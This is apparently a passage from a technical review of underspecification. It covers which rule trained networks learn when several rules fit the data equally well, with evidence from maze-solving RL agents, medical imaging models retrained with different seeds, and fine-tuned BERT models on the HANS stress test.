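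In the original test, most of the 100 agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, and several had no preference. But when the line was green instead of red, many of the same agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. Both kinds of agent solved the mazes efficiently.

The explanation lies in how a computer represents colour, as separate red, green and blue channels. Yellow is bright in both red and green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line using either channel. An agent that relies on the red channel can detect the yellow gem but has trouble detecting a green line, while one that relies on the green channel can detect both, and in that channel the green line looks much like the yellow line it was trained to find. An agent's apparent preference for colour or shape may therefore start with which channel it happened to learn to use.

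The textured backgrounds explain why the green and red lines gave different results. The backgrounds' colours were not evenly spread across the channels, so the yellow line was probably easier to pick out in one channel than in another. With plain black backgrounds, the results for the two lines were much more similar. When the agents had to choose between a red line and a green line, they split about evenly, and many had no strong preference.

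An agent's choice between red and green lines accounted for 56% of the variation in its choice between the gem and the red line, so the choice of channel leaves much of the variation unexplained. It also doesn't explain the results for 100 agents trained to reach a red line on a black background. Only the red channel contains the object in that setting, so the researchers expected the agents to agree when given a yellow line and a red gem, but they split about evenly.

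Rare outcomes also appeared among agents trained in exactly the same way. The researchers trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three channels. Only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining fully competent. A developer who retrained an agent 20 times would probably never see this outcome.

### Later experiments with goals that earn equal reward

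Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, extended the colour and shape task to agents with more than one stage of training. Each agent learned to reach an object with a fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross, and some then learned to reach another object. The researchers tested 108 agents on all 276 pairs drawn from 24 objects, with 100 mazes for each pair.

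Training never required the agents to choose between objects, but their choices were mostly consistent. A model fitted to each agent's choices gave every object a score, with a larger difference between two scores meaning a more reliable choice. The scores correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 90% of pairs held out from the fitting. The agents usually gave some weight to both shape and colour, with shape counting for more overall. This differs from what Ramanauskas and Şimşek found, but the images, colours and networks differed too.

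The researchers predict these preferences with a model like the earlier linear example with two weights. In the model, an object's value to the agent is the value of its colour plus the value of its shape. Training raises the goal object's total to a fixed target but does not determine how much of it comes from colour and how much from shape. That depends on how quickly the network learns each feature and on what it learned before.

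For example, suppose the target is 1 and shape is twice as salient as colour. In a simplified version of their model, each feature's share is proportional to the square of its salience, so an agent trained on a blue cross assigns a value of 0.8 to crosses and 0.2 to blue. If it then trains on a red cross, it already values crosses at 0.8, so only 0.2 is left to add, and red gets 0.04. An agent trained on a red cross from the start would assign 0.2 to red. The agent trained in two stages would prefer a blue object to a red one of the same shape, although its latest goal was red.

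The results fit the general pattern. Values from the first stage persisted, and agents learned less about the new feature when the two goals shared another feature. However, a version of the model that ignored the order of the stages predicted the agents' choices almost as well, so order accounts for a fairly small part of the variation. With only one seed per training sequence, it is hard to separate the effect of a particular sequence from chance.

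In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) varied how much of the training data distinguishes the intended rule from the shortcut. In one of their tasks, a mouse earns a reward for reaching cheese in a maze. If the cheese is always in the top left corner, going to the corner earns the same reward as going to the cheese. The researchers moved the cheese away from the corner in a share α of the training mazes, with α ranging from 0 to 10%.

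With standard training, the mouse kept heading for the corner until α reached about 10%. In another task, where the cheese normally sat on a dish, an α of about 1% was enough to teach the mouse to follow the cheese. The two rules earn exactly the same training reward only when α = 0, and nearly the same when α is very small. At a few per cent, the intended rule already earns noticeably more, so the failures there are due more to the training method than to a lack of evidence.

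*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) uses a simplified version of this task to measure how complex the two rules are. It extends the LLC to reinforcement learning by replacing the loss with regret, the amount by which an agent's expected reward falls short of the best possible. In the main setting, the cheese was in the corner in 40% of mazes and at a random location in the others. The table gives average estimates from 25 runs.

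| Stage of training | Behaviour | Estimated LLC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left at random | 28 |
| 2 | Heads for the top left corner, passing through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 |
| 3 | Goes directly to the cheese | 329 |

Testing the argument for simple misaligned solutions requires measuring the shortcut and the intended rule in the same network on the same training distribution, as this experiment does. The shortcut had a much lower LLC, and the agents learned it first. But going to the corner earned less reward than the intended rule in this setting, and the agents eventually stopped doing it. The LLC depends on the training distribution, so these estimates do not apply directly to α = 0, where the two rules earn exactly the same reward.

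The estimates also fell gradually late in the third stage, although the agents' behaviour hardly changed. Training seems to have produced simpler implementations of the same rule. A comparison between rules therefore has to account for how long each network trained.

### How exact the ties were and how the runs divided

| Experiment | Tie between the designed rules | Differences between runs |
|---|---|---|
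| Brackets | Exact in the labels | Distinct rules with one layer, wide spread with three |
| Questions | Exact in the question examples | Stable runs at 0% or 100%, unstable runs in between |
| Group tables | Exact in the labels, but final losses differed | Two distinct groups, with at least 90% of runs learning neither |
| Yellow line | Exact in reward, but objects were easier to see in some channels | Strong preferences and indifference in the same setting |
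| Colour and shape in stages | Exact in reward | Graded preferences, with one run per training sequence |
| Cheese in the corner | Exact only when α = 0 | Not directly comparable, since α also varied |

Two rules that tie exactly on labels or reward may not be equally good for a particular network. The yellow line earned the same reward however an agent detected it, but an agent using a less visible channel would sometimes have missed it and taken longer to finish. The shared products fitted both groups perfectly, yet the networks reached different losses. To isolate the effect of complexity, an experiment would have to check that networks following either rule reach the same loss.

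Li and colleagues interpret their clusters as evidence that a model follows a rule either completely or not at all. The one-layer models and the stable question-formation runs support this, but the evidence from the deeper bracket models is less clear. Of the 180 models with two or three layers, 147 neither counted perfectly nor labelled at least 90% of the test strings false.

A model can also get an intermediate score by following a single rule between counting and nesting. Such a rule could require equal counts but let the closing brackets get ahead by up to k. With k = 0 this is nesting, and with a large enough k it is counting. Every version in between also fits the training data perfectly. On test strings of 20 brackets, the versions with k = 1, 2 and 3 would label about 75%, 46% and 23% false. A three-layer model that scores 46% might be following the k = 2 rule exactly, mixing counting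 and nesting, or still switching between them. Its total score would be the same in each case, so telling them apart requires its answers on individual strings at several points in training.

An agent can blend colour and shape by giving some weight to each and still reach every object in training. Solutions along the line in the linear example with two weights can also blend the two rules and still fit the training data. Two multiplication tables can't be blended this way, because each product has a single answer. Even so, the networks most often completed a table that matched neither group.

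## Medical imaging models retrained with different random seeds

The researchers designed the bracket and maze tasks, so they knew at least two rules that fit the training data. They have no list of such rules for a model that reads retinal photographs or X-rays, but retraining the model with different seeds can still show that the data don't determine which rule it learns. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* uses this test on several models, including two for medical imaging.

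### How the test works

The researchers train the same model several times, changing only the seed. They confirm that the models score about equally well on held-out data, then run a stress test on each. If the stress-test scores differ, they check three properties of the spread before attributing it to underspecification.

- Size: the scores should vary much more than the held-out scores do, or by an amount comparable to the difference between two network architectures.
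- Unpredictability: a model's held-out score should say little about its stress-test score. Otherwise the models were not really equal, and ordinary validation could pick the best one.
- Systematic differences: the models should differ in how they process the inputs, and not just in their luck on a few test images.

D'Amour and colleagues found clear evidence of this with everyday photographs. They trained 50 networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Accuracy on held-out photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points across the networks. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, the standard deviation was 2.4 points.

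A test for systematic differences among the 50 networks compared their spread in accuracy with the spread expected if errors fell on them at random. Chance would rarely produce a spread as large as the one on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings (p = 0.002), but it could easily produce the spread on ordinary ImageNet photographs (p = 0.20).

A wide spread in results across seeds reveals underspecification, which can also be present when the results are similar. A failure that every model shares may come from a structural conflict like the one with ink marks.

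### Retinal photographs from an unfamiliar camera

One of the two medical models detects diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. The researchers fine-tuned a network pretrained on ImageNet ten times on retinal photographs from the United States and India, varying only the random initial weights at the fine-tuning stage. The stress test used photographs from a camera type absent from training, because such a model would be most useful where doctors are scarce, and clinics there may use many kinds of camera.

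The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen image with the disease than to one without it. AUC varied more between the ten models on the new camera than on the standard test set or on most of the familiar camera types taken separately. Because the new camera had only 287 photographs, against 3,712 in the standard test set, the researchers tested whether the difference in AUC's standard deviation between the two sets could be due to chance. The test gave z = 2.47, with a one-sided p-value of 0.007.

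Two of the models also differed in calibration. In a well-calibrated model, for example, about 30% of the images assigned a 30% risk show the disease. The two models' calibration curves were nearly identical on each of the four familiar camera types but clearly different on the new camera. A clinic that referred every patient above a fixed risk could therefore refer different numbers of patients depending on the seed, and testing on the standard test set would not have revealed this.

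### Skin conditions by skin type

The other medical model classifies skin conditions from photographs. The researchers again fine-tuned ten copies with different initial weights. This time, for the stress test, they evaluated the copies on the standard test set separately by skin type, using the Fitzpatrick scale, which classifies skin by how it responds to sunlight.

Accuracy varied more within some skin types than overall, especially types II and IV. Some extra variation is inevitable because averages over smaller groups are noisier. To allow for this, the researchers shuffled the skin-type labels among the photographs many times and measured how much accuracy varied within the shuffled groups. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produced at least as much variation as the real grouping.

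| Skin type | Photographs | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| II | 437 | 0.29 |
| III | 2,619 | 0.54 |
| IV | 798 | 0.03 |
| V | 109 | 0.42 |

Only the result for skin type IV stood out from sampling noise. Even that result is weak, because four independent tests have about an 11% chance of producing at least one p-value of 0.03 or lower when there is no real effect. D'Amour and colleagues call the p-values exploratory. The skin types may also contain errors, since trained laypeople estimated them from old photographs, as D'Amour and Heller point out. The skin experiment can guide further tests, but the retinal experiment provides stronger evidence.

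### Whether held-out scores predict transfer

Ten models are too few to check unpredictability, because a rank correlation across them has to reach about 0.65 before we can distinguish it from zero. The 1,000 genetic risk scores described earlier allow a far more precise check, although they differed in which genetic variants they used rather than in their seeds.

Across the 1,000 scores, the rank correlation between performance on British participants and on others was 0.135 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.20), which is small but distinguishable from zero. One score used the variants that PLINK, a popular genetics program, selects by a standard rule. It did slightly better than the scores with randomly chosen variants on British participants, where developers would normally look for an advantage, but no better on other participants.

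### How much of the spread is noise

Two models can get different scores on a test set even if they are equally accurate on the distribution it came from. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, argues that this accounts for most of the variation between seeds in ordinary training. He separates the variation in true accuracy, which he calls distribution-wise variance, from the variation due to the limited number of test examples. Averaged over test sets of n examples,

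variance of the test-set error = (1 − 1/n) · variance of the true error + (1/n) · average variance on a single example.

The last quantity reflects how often one run classifies an example correctly and another run gets it wrong. Its contribution shrinks as the test set grows, while variation in the true error remains.

Jordan trained a network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The best and worst runs differed by 1.4 percentage points on the 10,000 test images. When he split the test set into halves, the quarter of runs that scored highest on one half scored only 0.02 points above average on the other, so their lead was almost entirely due to chance.

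The errors on different images were also nearly independent. For example, 36.2% of the networks classified one image correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the errors were independent, 21.97% would classify both correctly, and 21.83% did. Independent errors on all the images would give test accuracy a standard deviation of 0.145 points, close to the observed 0.149. Jordan subtracted the variance that independent errors explain and estimated that true accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.033 points.

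He also derives a rule of thumb for two-class problems. If the true error rates hardly differ between runs, the variance of the test-set error is about the average error rate divided by 2n, where n is the number of test images. The formula assumes a form of calibration across runs, so that, for example, about 30% of the images that 30% of the networks label positive are really positive. For a two-class model with a 10% error rate, the test-set error would have a standard deviation of about 0.4 percentage points on 3,712 images and 1.3 points on 287.

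This matters for the retinal experiment, which compared test sets of those sizes, because AUC, like accuracy, is noisier on smaller test sets. D'Amour and colleagues intended their z-test to account for the difference in size, and it does allow for imprecision in both estimated standard deviations. But it compares them directly, and we would expect the smaller set to have the larger standard deviation even if all ten models were equally good. The p-value of 0.007 is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. The calibration curves, which include error bars, are better evidence that the models differed.

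### Real differences on shifted test sets

Jordan's experiments show that noise does not explain the variation on shifted data. He trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet and estimated the standard deviation of their true accuracy on five distributions.

| Test set | Relation to the training data | Standard deviation of true accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | Same distribution | 0.034 points |
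| ImageNet-V2 | Collected to match ImageNet | 0.071 points |
| ObjectNet | Shifted | 0.179 points |
| ImageNet-R | Shifted, with many sketch-like images | 0.181 points |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Shifted, with sketches in place of photographs | 0.257 points |

These estimates exclude the noise from a limited test set, so the networks themselves differed more on the shifted data. This agrees with D'Amour and colleagues' result on ObjectNet, which they obtained by a different method. But the differences are modest. On ImageNet-Sketch, Jordan calculates that every 50 runs will contain, on average, a pair whose accuracy differs by more than one point.

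No seed produced a network that was generally more robust than the others. A network's accuracy on one test set explained less than 1% of the variation in its accuracy on another for every pair of sets except ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, where it explained 14%. Testing networks from several seeds on photographs from one new camera may therefore be of little help in predicting which will be most accurate on photographs from another.

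### Equal averages, different patients

Models trained with different random seeds can have the same true accuracy and still give the same patient different diagnoses. When errors are independent across runs, they fall on different images, so different patients receive a wrong answer.

In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained each of four network architectures 50 times on each of five datasets: abdominal CT scans, blood cell images, breast ultrasounds, retinal scans and X-rays. They varied only the initial weights of the last layer. Of the 1,000 models, 998 were statistically indistinguishable from the most accurate model with the same architecture and dataset. The breast ultrasound test set was too small to distinguish even some models whose measured accuracy differed by up to 16 points.

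The share of images on which the 50 models did not all agree ranged from 1.2% for one architecture on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasound. A larger network reduced disagreement when it also improved accuracy. On breast ultrasound, it raised accuracy from 84.7% to 89.1% and the share of images with unanimous predictions by 12.8 points. On X-rays, it improved neither accuracy nor agreement.

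Lockfisch and colleagues did not test their models on data from other hospitals, so their experiment shows only that the models disagree on in-distribution data. This disagreement is not enough to conclude that the models learned different rules, because two models that use the same features can still disagree about borderline images.

The disagreement is also hard to trace to any particular random choice. In one of Jordan's experiments, multiplying a single weight by 1.001 before training made two otherwise identical runs disagree on 5.14% of test images, compared with 5.19% for runs with completely different seeds. Recording the seed lets other researchers reproduce a model, but its answers for borderline patients are still just as arbitrary.

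### Claims that one model beats another

Seed variance also weakens published claims that a new imaging model outperforms an older one. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (2025) provides a way to estimate the probability that such a claim is false. According to Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, that probability exceeded 5% in 86% of the classification papers it covered and 53% of the papers on segmentation, the outlining of structures such as tumours.

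The original method accounts for the limited number of test patients but treats each model's training run as fixed. Sanchez and colleagues add the seed variance of both models. For segmentation, the squared standard error of the difference between models A and B becomes

SE² = (s_A² + s_B² − 2r · s_A · s_B) / n + δ_A² + δ_B².

Here s is the standard deviation of a model's Dice scores across patients, r is the correlation between the two models' scores on the same patients, n is the number of test patients, and δ is the standard deviation between seeds. The first part shrinks as n grows, but the two δ terms do not.

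With their values of s = 0.197, r = 0.67 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives the smallest lead that keeps the probability of a false claim below 5%.

| Test patients | Lead needed without seed variance | Lead needed with seed variance |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.050 | 0.055 |
| 100 | 0.027 | 0.035 |
| 1,000 | 0.008 | 0.025 |
| 10,000 | 0.003 | 0.023 |

With 30 test patients, the seed adds little to the uncertainty caused by the small test set. With 10,000, almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the seed. A lead of 0.01 would have about a 24% probability of being false even with unlimited test patients. Sanchez and colleagues conclude from their simulations that a convincing claim needs a lead of more than 3 percentage points in Dice or accuracy. For classification, they find that even a 6-point lead is unreliable with fewer than 300 test images.

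These thresholds are probably too high for large test sets. A δ of 0.01 is typical of earlier studies in which δ ranged from 0.002 to 0.024, but those studies tested on only 16 to 188 patients. By Jordan's analysis, their seed variance must include some noise from the small test sets, and the first part of the formula already accounts for that noise. Sanchez and colleagues also expect seed variance to be smaller on larger datasets, although it may remain large within subgroups.

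The seed terms apply to claims about methods. A researcher who recommends one architecture over another needs to know how other training runs would have turned out, but a hospital choosing between two specific trained models doesn't. Averaging the outputs of several networks reduces the problem, and in one dataset on lymph node metastases it cut δ from 0.024 to 0.005.

Some researchers now account for seed variance when judging whether a new method is better. *Data-Quality-Aware Fundus Classification with Anatomy-Guided Glaucoma Assessment and Cross-Dataset Evaluation* (2026) decided in advance to count a new way of combining retinal networks as an improvement only if its average gain in accuracy exceeded 0.0045, the estimated noise between seeds, and the gain was positive for all three seeds. Neither of the two new methods met both conditions. However, all the tests on external datasets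 used the model from a single seed, so they don't measure seed variance on external data, where it is likely to be larger.

### Tests at other hospitals

The largest spread between seeds at a new hospital comes from Camelyon17, the collection of tissue images from several hospitals. In *WILDS*, models trained with ten different seeds were consistently accurate on held-out images from the training hospitals, but their accuracy at the test hospital had a standard deviation of 6.4 points. Some seeds did well everywhere, yet the researchers could not reliably identify them in advance, even with a validation set from another unseen hospital. They therefore ask for Camelyon17 submissions to use ten seeds instead of the usual three.

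*Accuracy on the Line* (2021) found an even wider range by combining many architectures and seeds. Among models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50% (chance) to 95%. Strong data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) reduced the variation but did not eliminate it.

The Camelyon17 test set contains tens of thousands of images, so independent errors could explain only a few tenths of a percentage point of the spread in accuracy between seeds. But many images come from the same slides and look alike, so a network may get a whole group of them right or wrong together. The models clearly differ on the test hospital's slides, though they might differ less on a broader sample of hospitals.

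### Recent results

Studies from 2026 report a wide range of seed effects on external data. In *A Modular Diabetic Retinopathy Analysis Framework for Lesion Segmentation and Severity Grading*, Boumeshed, Cherfa and colleagues (2026) trained a network four times, each with a different seed, to grade diabetic retinopathy on APTOS, a public set of retinal photographs. They tested it on Messidor-2, a separate set of 1,744 photographs, and measured agreement with the reference grades by weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

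| Measure over four seeds | APTOS | Messidor-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average kappa | 0.882 | 0.410 |
| Standard deviation | 0.009 | 0.057 |
| Lowest to highest | 0.873 to 0.893 | 0.327 to 0.455 |

The external test set is almost five times as large as the 366-image APTOS test set, so noise from a small sample cannot explain why the spread is six times wider. Sensitivity, the share of cases needing referral that a network detected, ranged from 16% to 35% on Messidor-2, with an average of 27.7% and a standard deviation of 8.2 points. If errors on different images were independent, the standard deviation could be at most √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the average sensitivity and n is the number of cases needing referral. With 457 such cases, the limit is 2.1 points. Counting the two eyes of each patient as a single case would raise it to about 3 points, still well below 8.2, so the four networks must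 have differed in something that affected many images at once.

The networks may not differ in the visual features they used. The network from the main run gave very low probabilities to diseased eyes in Messidor-2, and the best threshold for referring a patient was 0.007 on that dataset, compared with 0.187 on APTOS. Networks that rank patients similarly could still differ widely in sensitivity if their probabilities shifted by different amounts.

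The seed also accounts for only a small part of the drop. Even the best of the four networks on Messidor-2 lost 0.417 in kappa, so most of the loss occurred with every seed. Boumeshed and colleagues list differences in cameras, patients and grading standards as possible causes, but their experiments could not separate their effects.

Other studies found that the seed could change which method looked best. *AdaSwitch3D* compared several ways to adapt a breast tumour model to MRI scans from hospitals absent from training. Each method's Dice score had a standard deviation of 0.044 to 0.057 across five seeds, larger than most of the differences between methods. The new method scored highest of the usable methods with the original seed, but with another seed it scored below a model with no adaptation.

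In *Detector-Stage Failures Account for Most of the Increase in the External Deficit*, Kaşkaya and Şen (2026) compared two systems for outlining brain tumours. One system first uses a detector to find the tumour, and they retrained this detector with different seeds. On scans from 95 patients in Nigeria, the seed materially affected how well this system outlined the tumour core. They could not establish with any of the seeds which system was better at this task.

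The effect was smaller but followed the same pattern in *Efficient and real-time polyp segmentation*, which concerns growths in the bowel. The standard deviation over five seeds was 0.005 to 0.006 on two familiar datasets and 0.014 to 0.020 on two unfamiliar ones.

Retraining sometimes produces only a narrow spread in performance. *TAP-Path* (2026) tested a pathology model on 433 external images of two kinds of cancer. Accuracy averaged 91.2% over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Independent errors alone could produce a standard deviation of up to 1.4 points, so there is no sign of real differences between the seeds. *GLINT* (2026) retrained a chest X-ray model with three seeds and reports standard deviations of about 0.003 in AUC on two public collections, PadChest and ChestXray14.

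How much results vary between seeds may also depend on the starting network. *Cracks in Embeddings* (2026) fine-tuned four pretrained networks on chest X-rays, then repeated this with three further seeds. The standard deviation in AUC was at most 0.001 for two of the networks, 0.006 for a third and 0.014 for the fourth, CheXWorld. CheXWorld's AUC was 0.616 with the original seed, tied with one of the two networks that varied least, but averaged 0.579 with the three further seeds. The experiment used a single test subset, so it does not show how these networks would compare at another hospital.

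Three seeds are also too few to show that a model is stable. If scores follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from about half the measured value to more than six times it. For the pathology model, the upper limit is about 5 points. The upper limit falls to just under three times the measured value with five seeds, and to just under twice with ten seeds.

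Many studies do not measure seed variance. *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification* states that all its results come from a single training run with unrecorded seeds, and that seed variation alone could account for its reported Dice improvement of 0.02.

D'Amour and Heller note that medical reporting guidelines have long included external validation, which tests a model on patients from outside the development data. This can show that one trained model works at a particular hospital. But when the random seed matters as much as it does on Camelyon17, the result does not carry over to a retrained version of the model, even if the developers use the same data and code.

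### Which rules the models learned

The retraining studies show that models with similar validation scores can behave differently elsewhere, but few of them identify the features responsible. To identify them, researchers would have to change one image feature at a time and compare how models from different seeds respond. Boumeshed and colleagues swapped the images' red and blue channels, but only for their main model. Its kappa fell by 0.173 to 0.700 on APTOS, and to 0.074 on Messidor-2, less than a fifth of its original value. That model clearly relies on colour. Repeating the swap on the other three models would show whether differences in their use of colour explain the spread between seeds.

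None of these experiments shows an exact tie. The 366 images in the APTOS test set give a 95% confidence interval for kappa from 0.831 to 0.909, which is wide enough to hide a real difference between the four networks. One network might have a lower risk on the training distribution than the others, and a much larger held-out set could reveal it. The evidence fits a near tie at the sample sizes medical researchers usually have.

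Models trained with different seeds can also agree because they have all learned the same shortcut. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* examined X-ray models whose developers had taken the images of infected and uninfected patients from separate datasets. The models could do well by recognising which dataset an image came from. Some of these shortcuts worked on external data too, so a model that relied on them could pass an external test. Retraining such a model with different seeds might produce consistent scores at every hospital tested, even if none of the networks had learned to recognise the disease.

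## Seed-to-seed variation in fine-tuned language models

Developers usually pretrain a language model on a large body of text, then fine-tune it on a smaller dataset for a particular task. Each stage has its own seed, and either seed can affect which rule the finished model follows.

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) ran an early large test of the fine-tuning seed in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, from the same pretrained weights. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and in the initial weights of a small classifier on top of the network. The task was natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The training data were 392,702 sentence pairs from the MNLI dataset.

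### A shortcut based on shared words

"The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A model can get this right by working out who paid whom, or by noticing that every word of the second sentence also appears in the first. The two rules give different answers if the first sentence is changed to "The actor was paid by the judge". It contains the same words, so a model using the word-overlap shortcut would still answer that the first sentence implies the second, which is now wrong.

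*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, a stress test built from such pairs. The word-overlap shortcut gives the right answer for half of them and the wrong answer for the other half. The table shows the accuracy of the 100 copies on five types of pair for which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Guessing would score 50%.

| Type of pair | First sentence | Second sentence | Lowest | Highest | Mean |
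|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | The doctor visited the lawyer | The lawyer visited the doctor | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Preposition | The tourist by the manager saw the artists | The artists saw the manager | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Relative clause | The actors saw the author who the judge advised | The author saw the judge | 9% | 67% | 33% |
| Conjunction | The doctors saw the athlete and the judge | The athlete saw the judge | 12% | 72% | 45% |
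| Passive | The student was stopped by the doctor | The student stopped the doctor | 0% | 4% | 1% |

On ordinary held-out pairs, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two of them gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average. On pairs with the subject and object swapped, scores ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%. The standard deviation was 17 points, whereas independent errors on 1,000 pairs would produce one of about one point.

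Every copy failed on the passive sentences, so comparing seeds would not have revealed that problem. HANS also tests for a narrower shortcut, which assumes that a sentence implies any unbroken run of its own words. On pairs that contradict it, such as "The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced", no copy averaged more than 14% accuracy. The seed therefore affected how the copies handled some kinds of sentence, but on others they all followed a shortcut.

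### Whether the training data contain counterexamples

The word-overlap shortcut and the intended rule would fit the training data equally well only if no training pair contradicted the shortcut. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen searched MNLI and found 2,158 pairs that support the shortcut and 261 that contradict it. In 133 of the 261, the first sentence contains a negation and the second does not, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can get these right with another shortcut, by answering "contradiction" whenever only the first sentence is negated. The other 128 are clear counterexamples, about one in every 3,000 training pairs.

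The shortcut and the intended rule fit the training data almost equally well. A model that gets all 261 contradicting pairs right would score only 0.07 percentage points higher than an otherwise identical model that gets them all wrong, a difference equivalent to six or seven pairs in the standard test set of 9,815. The scores of the 100 copies spanned 1.2 points. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) used a looser definition in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* and counted 727 contradicting pairs, but even these would change accuracy by only 0.19 points.

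These few pairs still have a large effect. Tu and colleagues took the training pairs in which the first sentence does not imply the second and removed those with the most word overlap. The more they removed, the worse the models did on HANS. When the removals reached 6.4%, most pretrained models scored close to 50% on HANS as a whole, about what a model that always followed the shortcut would score. Removing the same number of random pairs did not have this effect. The models' partial success on HANS therefore depended on counterexamples in the fine-tuning data, and pretraining alone was not enough.

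The models also learned slowly from these pairs. Tu and colleagues fine-tuned for 20 passes through the data instead of the usual three or four. Accuracy on ordinary pairs levelled off after about three passes, but accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. The training loss on the counterexamples took more than 15 passes to approach zero. The simplified model of exclusive-or training behaves similarly.

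The 100 copies were trained for only three passes over the data, so some of the variation between them may reflect how much each had learned from the counterexamples by then. The later experiment trained models for longer, and their results still varied. Across five seeds, BERT's accuracy had a standard deviation of 3.4 points on HANS and 0.1 on ordinary pairs. However, the researchers chose each run's checkpoint for its accuracy on ordinary pairs, so the five models may have trained for different lengths of time.

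### Separate basins in the loss

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, used the same 100 copies to ask whether models that behave differently also lie in different regions of parameter space. For two copies with weights θ_A and θ_B, they measured the loss of the blended networks

αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B, for α between 0 and 1.

Two copies lie in the same basin if the loss stays low for every α, and a barrier separates them if it rises in between. The researchers measured the largest rise along the line between each pair of copies, using only the loss on ordinary MNLI sentence pairs. When they grouped the copies by these measurements, the copies fell into two clusters.

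| | Larger cluster (88 copies) | Smaller cluster (12 copies) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary pairs | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| Accuracy on pairs that contradict the word-overlap shortcut | 30.1% | 9.6% |
| Standard deviation of that accuracy | 11.0 points | 3.3 points |

Juneja and colleagues conclude that models in the smaller cluster treat a sentence as an unordered set of words, while those in the larger one use its grammatical structure. But the models in the larger cluster seem to have learned a shortcut that relies more on grammar, not the intended rule. The cluster still scored well below chance, and its members tended to do worse on pairs such as "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The artist slept", where the second sentence is a complete clause of the first.

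The table's figures imply that cluster membership accounts for about 29% of the variance in accuracy on the contradicting pairs. Most of the variation lies within the larger cluster, so the two basins do not correspond to two clear-cut rules.

The clusters differ slightly in accuracy on ordinary pairs, by 0.5 points. That gap is 2.5 times the standard deviation within the larger cluster, so choosing a model by its ordinary accuracy would tend to avoid the smaller one. The researchers found a similar split among 100 models trained to recognise duplicate questions from the website Quora, and those clusters differed more clearly on ordinary data than on the stress test.

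The barriers exist only along straight lines. Curved paths also connect the clusters, and the ordinary loss stays almost constant along them, so the two kinds of model resemble solutions on the line w₁ + w₂ = 1 in the linear example. But gradient descent does not usually follow such a path. When the Quora models trained for longer, some near the boundary drifted towards the larger cluster, while those near the centre of the smaller cluster moved further into it.

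Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, investigated where in the network the difference arises. They took the ten copies that scored best on the contradicting pairs and the ten that scored worst, and joined the early layers of one copy to the later layers of another. On ordinary pairs, these hybrids were almost as accurate as the originals when the join was in the first three-quarters of the network. When the join was later, accuracy dropped noticeably if the two parts came from different groups, but hardly at all if they came from the same group. The copies apparently compute similar features in their early layers and differ in how the last few layers use them.

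Fine-tuned language models do not always fall into clear basins. Juneja and colleagues found no clear clusters among fine-tuned copies of RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but was trained on about ten times as much text. These copies also did better than BERT's on the contradicting pairs. Of 48 BERT models fine-tuned to judge whether sentences are grammatical, only one was separated from the rest, and it generalised best.

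### Gender shortcuts and the seeds of both stages

The 100 copies shared one pretrained network, so they could not show the effect of the pretraining seed. D'Amour and colleagues varied both the pretraining and fine-tuning seeds. They pretrained a larger, 340-million-parameter version of BERT five times on the same text, then fine-tuned each network 20 times for each task.

In one task, a model scores how similar two sentences are in meaning. To measure whether a model associates an occupation with a gender, the researchers computed, for example,

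similarity("a woman is walking", "a doctor is walking") − similarity("a man is walking", "a doctor is walking").

This difference should average zero for a model that makes no such association. The researchers computed it for many occupations and correlated the results with US labour statistics on the percentage of women in each. A high correlation means that the model's scores follow the gender balance of real occupations, although the task gives no reason for this.

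In the other task, a model decides which of two people a pronoun refers to. The wording of each test sentence determines the answer, but a model could instead guess from the pronoun's gender and the occupation mentioned.

| | Sentence similarity | Pronouns |
|---|---|---|
| Score on ordinary test data | 0.87 to 0.90 (correlation with human ratings) | 96.0% to 96.5% (accuracy) |
| Correlation with occupational statistics | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.26 to 0.51 |
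| Rank correlation between the two measures | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| Share of variance in the gender correlation due to the pretraining seed | About 30% | About 26% |

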